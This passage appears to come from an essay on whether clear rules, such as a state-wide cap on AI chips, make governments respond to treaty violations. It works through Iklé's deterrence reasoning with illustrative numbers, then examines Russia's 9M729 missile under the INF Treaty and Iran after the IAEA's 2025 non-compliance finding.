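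*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up. The injured state might also care more about other policies than about punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. A violator therefore had reason to plan for the aftermath as carefully as for the concealment.

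The inequality used earlier for firms, p × q × L > G, expresses the same idea. For a state, q is the chance that other states respond once they have detected the evasion, and L is what their response costs it. Let p = 0.5, L = 100 and G = 10, in arbitrary units. If q is 0.1, the average loss is

0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5

which is half the gain, so evasion pays. If q is 0.3, the average loss is 15, and evasion doesn't pay. The two sides balance at q = 0.2. For superintelligence, a government might put G far higher. If G were 60, no value of q would be enough, because even a certain response would cost only 50 on average.

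Iklé also separated responses that restore the balance from responses that punish. If one state secretly builds a forbidden weapon and the other then builds it too, the violator has lost only its lead. In the inequality's terms, the response takes away G and adds nothing. The violator's average gain is then

(1 − p × q) × G

which is 8.5 when q is 0.3, and never falls below zero even if detection and response are both certain. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only a response that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied can deter, and that requires the injured states to accept costs of their own, including higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race.

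### Whether clear rules bring a response

An aggregation rule does not change L, and it affects G only by making evasion harder. The main argument for it is that it raises q. Under a state-wide cap, other governments need only accept a count, without judging the suspected state's motives. Governments that agree on what happened should find it easier to respond together.

A good reply is that states that don't want to act will ignore even a clear breach, or claim to find it unclear. Roberts thinks Washington damaged its own credibility with poorly supported accusations, such as its claim in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins in Asia. But he adds that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. He also observes that the danger is often local. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations,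 and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

Each side's claim is easier to see if we split q into the chance that enough states agree there was a breach and the chance that they act once they agree. The values in the table are invented, and p, L and G are the same as before, so a state benefits from evasion whenever the average loss is below 10.

| Situation | Chance that states agree | Chance that they then act | q | Average loss |
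|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, willing states | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Clear rule, willing states | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Clear rule, reluctant states | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| Undisputed breach, reluctant states | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

On these numbers, a clear rule is decisive when states are fairly willing to act and has almost no effect when they aren't. The two chances are also connected in practice. A clear rule removes a convenient excuse, which may push a few hesitant governments into acting, but a government determined to do nothing will say it still has doubts.

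### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty counted a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far its owner chose to test it.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described tests that sound very much like structuring. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but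 together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The treaty's limits applied to what the missile could do, so dividing the tests gave Russia no legal defence.

The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new missile, and Russia disputed the facts. It said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and in January 2019 it displayed one to foreign officers. The officers couldn't determine the missile's range by looking at it, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States had kept most of its evidence secret to protect its sources. NATO's members jointly endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, more than four years after it became public. Although the rule was clear, other governments were slow to agree because they couldn't check the fact it depended on.

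President Trump had announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, before NATO's statement that Russia had violated it, so the allies' agreement did not cause the American withdrawal. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended that August. Within weeks the United States tested its own ground-launched missile at a range of more than 500 kilometres. Some American officials had wanted to leave the treaty anyway, because China was not a party and had built many missiles of the banned type.

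Russia kept its missile, the 9M729. The United States had put two Russian companies on its export blacklist in 2017, but its main response only gave it the same freedom that Russia had taken, which is what Iklé meant by restoring the balance. In 2025, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by the limits it had promised to observe after the treaty ended. That autumn, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the missile at their country, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

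The case gives some support to the claim about q. Other governments can check a count of chips more easily than a missile's fuel capacity, so a state-wide cap might bring agreement in less than four years. But the case also shows a government choosing its response partly for reasons that had little to do with the violation.

### Iran after the June 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the German broadcaster DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 in favour. No member has a veto, so the three opponents couldn't block the finding. But the resolution postponed the next step, a report to the Security Council, until the board could agree on the report's timing and content. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

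Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, so the finding almost certainly did not cause it. The strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

UN sanctions returned that September after Britain, France and Germany made a complaint, although Russia and China objected. When the Security Council lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a complaint by any member of the deal, unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help the accuser. An AI treaty could copy this rule, which resembles the inspection rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

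The finding against Iran couldn't make anyone carry out the UN sanctions. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that the committee that should oversee them has effectively stopped working because Russia and China reject its legitimacy.

In November 2025 the board urged Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations Security Council resolutions* (IAEA, 2026). The board regretted that Iran had remedied nothing in a year, and again postponed the report.

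The board ordered the report on 9 September 2026, 15 months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Support had grown from 19 votes, though some of the board's members had changed in the meantime. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Security Council as unlikely. Russia and China, which can veto such action, said that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

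By then, little about the facts was in dispute. Iran openly refused access. It told the board in September that the strikes had made safe access impossible, and in November it told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed under American threats. The four Western powers replied that no technical obstacle remained (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The governments disagreed about who was to blame and what to do next. This counts against the claim that clarity brings a response. Russia and China had other reasons to side with Iran that a clearer rule would not have removed.

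Iran did suffer heavily, with two wars, renewed sanctions and the death of its leader. In the inequality, losses on that scale should deter almost anyone who expects them, but Iran may have expected much less. It can also conclude from what happened that it would have been safer with a bomb. The most severe responses came from two governments acting on their own judgement, and they did not bring Iran back into compliance.

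The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for a year and a half. Iran had told the agency in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.
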